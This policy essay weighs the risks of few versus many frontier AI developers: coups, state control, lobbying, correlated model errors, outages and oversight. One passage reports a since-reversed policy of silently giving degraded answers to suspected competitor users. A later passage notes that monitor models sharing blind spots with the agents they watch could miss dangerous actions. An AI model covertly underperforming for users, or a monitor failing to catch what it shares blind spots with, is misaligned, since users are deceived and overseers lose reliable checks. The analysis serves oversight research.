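More projects also mean more people who could attempt a coup. Suppose each project's leader has a 1% chance of trying, and nobody could stop the leader if there were only one project. With five projects, the chance that at least one leader tries is about 5%, so five are safer than one only if rivals and other institutions would stop more than about four in five attempts. The real threshold is probably lower, because a leader with close rivals has less of an advantage and less reason to try.

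Another possibility is a project that several governments run together, so that no single one controls it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, but most of the series is unfinished, and the group doesn't plan to continue this line of research.

### Control moving into the state

The state may end up in control without anyone planning a merger. Leicht expects this to happen gradually, because governments won't tolerate dangerous capabilities being available to anyone who wants them. Officials will ask developers whether someone could steal a model, copy it by distillation or get around its safeguards. A company can honestly answer only that this is unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy an official responsible for national security.

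Each incident then leads to a new restriction, and critics get only part of it withdrawn. The US government's interventions in 2026 fit this pattern, since Anthropic got its models back only after agreeing to new conditions. Control could also last longer than it did over earlier technologies, because frontier AI depends on huge data centers and large investments, and a government could use advanced AI to watch who else was building it.

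Leicht thinks the security risks are real, so he proposes dividing control instead of resisting it altogether. His main suggestions are:

- Civilian agencies such as CAISI should stay involved. Intelligence agencies can classify information and then argue that only they know enough to make decisions.
- Congress should pass a modest law soon, even if waiting might produce a better one. Laws passed in a crisis, such as the PATRIOT Act, have often given more power to the executive branch.
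- Outside evaluators should become so good at testing models that the government has little reason to do the work in secret.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and an independent body should investigate accidents. The model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence but doesn't regulate anyone.

He admits that none of these proposals would stop a government determined to take control. They are more likely to influence officials who would prefer not to be responsible for AI, and he thinks there are many such officials. Dividing authority could also slow the response to a new danger, which matters when a developer's lead lasts only a few months.

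### Private gatekeepers

Konwinski worries more about the companies. His example is a policy that let Anthropic silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. He thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its to make. He considers many of the people who run frontier developers thoughtful, but writes that good intentions don't amount to a system of governance.

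Anthropic may have had a security reason, since worse answers make distillation harder. But the measure also hinders legitimate competitors, and users can't judge whether it is justified if they don't know about it. The episode is somewhat reassuring because criticism alone changed the policy and unhappy users could have gone to another developer, though both remedies depend on people finding out about the measure.

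The open research commons that Konwinski proposes wouldn't fully replace the companies either. He accepts that it couldn't match the largest developers' budgets, though he hopes having less money would push it toward new methods. It could probably check many of the companies' safety claims, but researchers who needed the newest models would still have to ask a company for access.

### Lobbying and regulatory capture

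In its federal disclosure, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first three months of the year. Fortune (2026) compared the spending of several companies with the same quarter a year earlier:

| Company | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.36 million | $1.56 million |
| OpenAI | $0.56 million | $1.02 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | about $3.7 million | $4.13 million |
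| Meta | about $8.0 million | $7.1 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled, but the four companies' combined spending rose by less than a tenth. The newer companies are catching up with firms that have lobbied heavily for years. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, both records (Quartz, 2026). Meta still spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

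Broader counts of lobbying spending are higher. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) finds that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. These figures may overlap. For example, OpenAI's total may already include the $330,000 that, according to the Revolving Door Project, it paid four outside firms in early 2026.

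AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is nearly five times the lobbying total POGO reports for three companies. But the donors don't all want the same thing, and POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight.

Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against big money in politics, argues that this spending drowns out the public. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Their main reasons were the environment and quality of life, so the poll doesn't show whether they object to a few companies controlling AI or think the number of developers affects safety.

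Spending also measures how much a company lobbied rather than whether it succeeded. Anthropic's lobbying spending hit a record in the second quarter, when the Commerce Department's export controls led to its models "going dark", according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Disclosures reveal little about motives either. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed that July, lists bills on export controls and distillation but doesn't state what the company wanted from them. Tighter rules on either could protect national security and also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

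To show capture, researchers would need to find a rule that helped the leading companies more than it helped safety, and evidence that those companies had shaped it. Anthropic's leaked bill is evidence of an attempt to shape a rule, but it was only a draft. The antitrust exemption that Google supports could help the leading companies, but safety groups support it too.

Even a well-meant safety rule can favor large companies if complying costs every company about the same. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a startup with $50 million would spend 20%. A size threshold, like the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law, can prevent this. For any company above that threshold, the same cost would be at most 2% of revenue.

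Thresholds therefore address much of the objection that safety rules crush small firms, but a small company can still build a dangerous model, and the New York emissions study found that competition increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones. Thresholds also don't stop large companies from influencing what a rule requires of them. If they persuade a regulator to accept tests they already pass, complying will cost them little and the rule will achieve little.

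### When different models make the same mistake

A thousand hospitals that rely on their own doctors' judgment will mostly make different mistakes, but if they all use one AI model, a single flaw can affect every hospital at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that institutions using the same model lose the benefit of having many decision-makers, because they share its errors. Using models from several developers helps only if those models make different mistakes.

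Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. They looked at cases in which two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
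| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. The effect of having the same developer is less clear. On Helm, it raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the accuracy of one of the two models raised it by more than 5. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement more, by about 7 points, and accuracy had a smaller effect. In both sets, though, models from different developers usually shared far more errors than chance would predict.

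A later test suggests that models still often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but voting couldn't identify which model was right.

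Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. A hard question with one tempting wrong answer will lead many models to the same mistake, as it would many people. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes models that agreed on an answer that a flawed test counted as wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on which models and questions researchers include, and on how much agreement they expect from independent models.

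Some pairs of models also differ more than the averages suggest. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of most models rose and fell together across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90. For Claude and Gemini, the correlation was only 0.12. A hospital that wants a second opinion should therefore check which models fail differently on its own tasks, because models from different companies may still fail in the same way.

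Shared errors may keep some job applicants from getting any interviews. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés, with each employer interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

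Other researchers think the harm is limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using a single algorithm makes it more likely that someone is shut out everywhere, and concludes that the objections aren't decisive in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

Those conclusions are less reassuring when AI systems check each other for safety. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company or family. A monitor that shares a blind spot with the agent it watches could miss a dangerous action in the same way.

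### Outages and the case for diversity

Having more developers protects better against outages than against mistakes the developers share. When two Anthropic models went offline for everyone in June 2026, customers could switch to another developer, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had been a monopoly.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. CSET uses the outage to argue that relying on a few products leaves critical infrastructure vulnerable. The failure was in ordinary software, but a widely used AI model could create the same kind of dependence.

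A second AI provider offers much less protection against outages if it runs on the same infrastructure as the first. Suppose two AI services are each down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If half of each service's outages come from a cloud provider they share, both will be down together for about 44 hours a year. Sharing a cloud provider is a realistic concern, since CSET reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2024.

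CSET also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical technology with the same blind spots. For years, the leading American companies all pursued ever-larger language models, and then DeepSeek surprised them with a cheaper approach. Defenders of large companies reply that only they have the resources to compete with China. CSET grants this some merit but argues that protected companies grow complacent, as American carmakers did before smaller Japanese cars arrived in the 1970s.

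This argument supports adding different kinds of developers more than it supports adding similar ones. A sixth company that trained a similar model on similar data in the same cloud would add little resilience. A smaller company with a different method might add more, even if its model were less capable.

### What oversight could do with the same developers

Public oversight could probably reduce abuse of power the most. Governments could require developers to let outsiders audit their models for secret loyalties, and to adopt security measures that even senior executives can't bypass. Forethought also recommends giving several independent groups access to the most advanced capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself. None of these measures requires more than one frontier developer. Forethought's recommendation that armed forces buy AI from several providers, however, requires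 at least two. Auditing a monopoly would also be harder, because auditors might not have AI good enough to find what the developer had hidden.

Oversight is a weaker remedy for capture because companies can capture the overseers. Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure of political spending and stricter rules to keep outside groups independent of candidates. It thinks a complete solution requires ending unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires.

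Governments can also make a dominant company share what it knows. In 1956, an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free. CSET cites research finding that this raised follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%, although AT&T kept its telephone monopoly. A similar order could make frontier developers share safety methods that wouldn't also help others build dangerous models.

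To limit the damage from shared faults, regulators could require hospitals and power companies to keep a tested backup system that uses a different developer's model and runs on a different cloud. They could also check whether a monitoring model has the same blind spots as the model it monitors. But regulators can't make the developers' models fail in different ways, and a single compulsory safety test might make the models more alike, because every developer would train its models to pass the same test.
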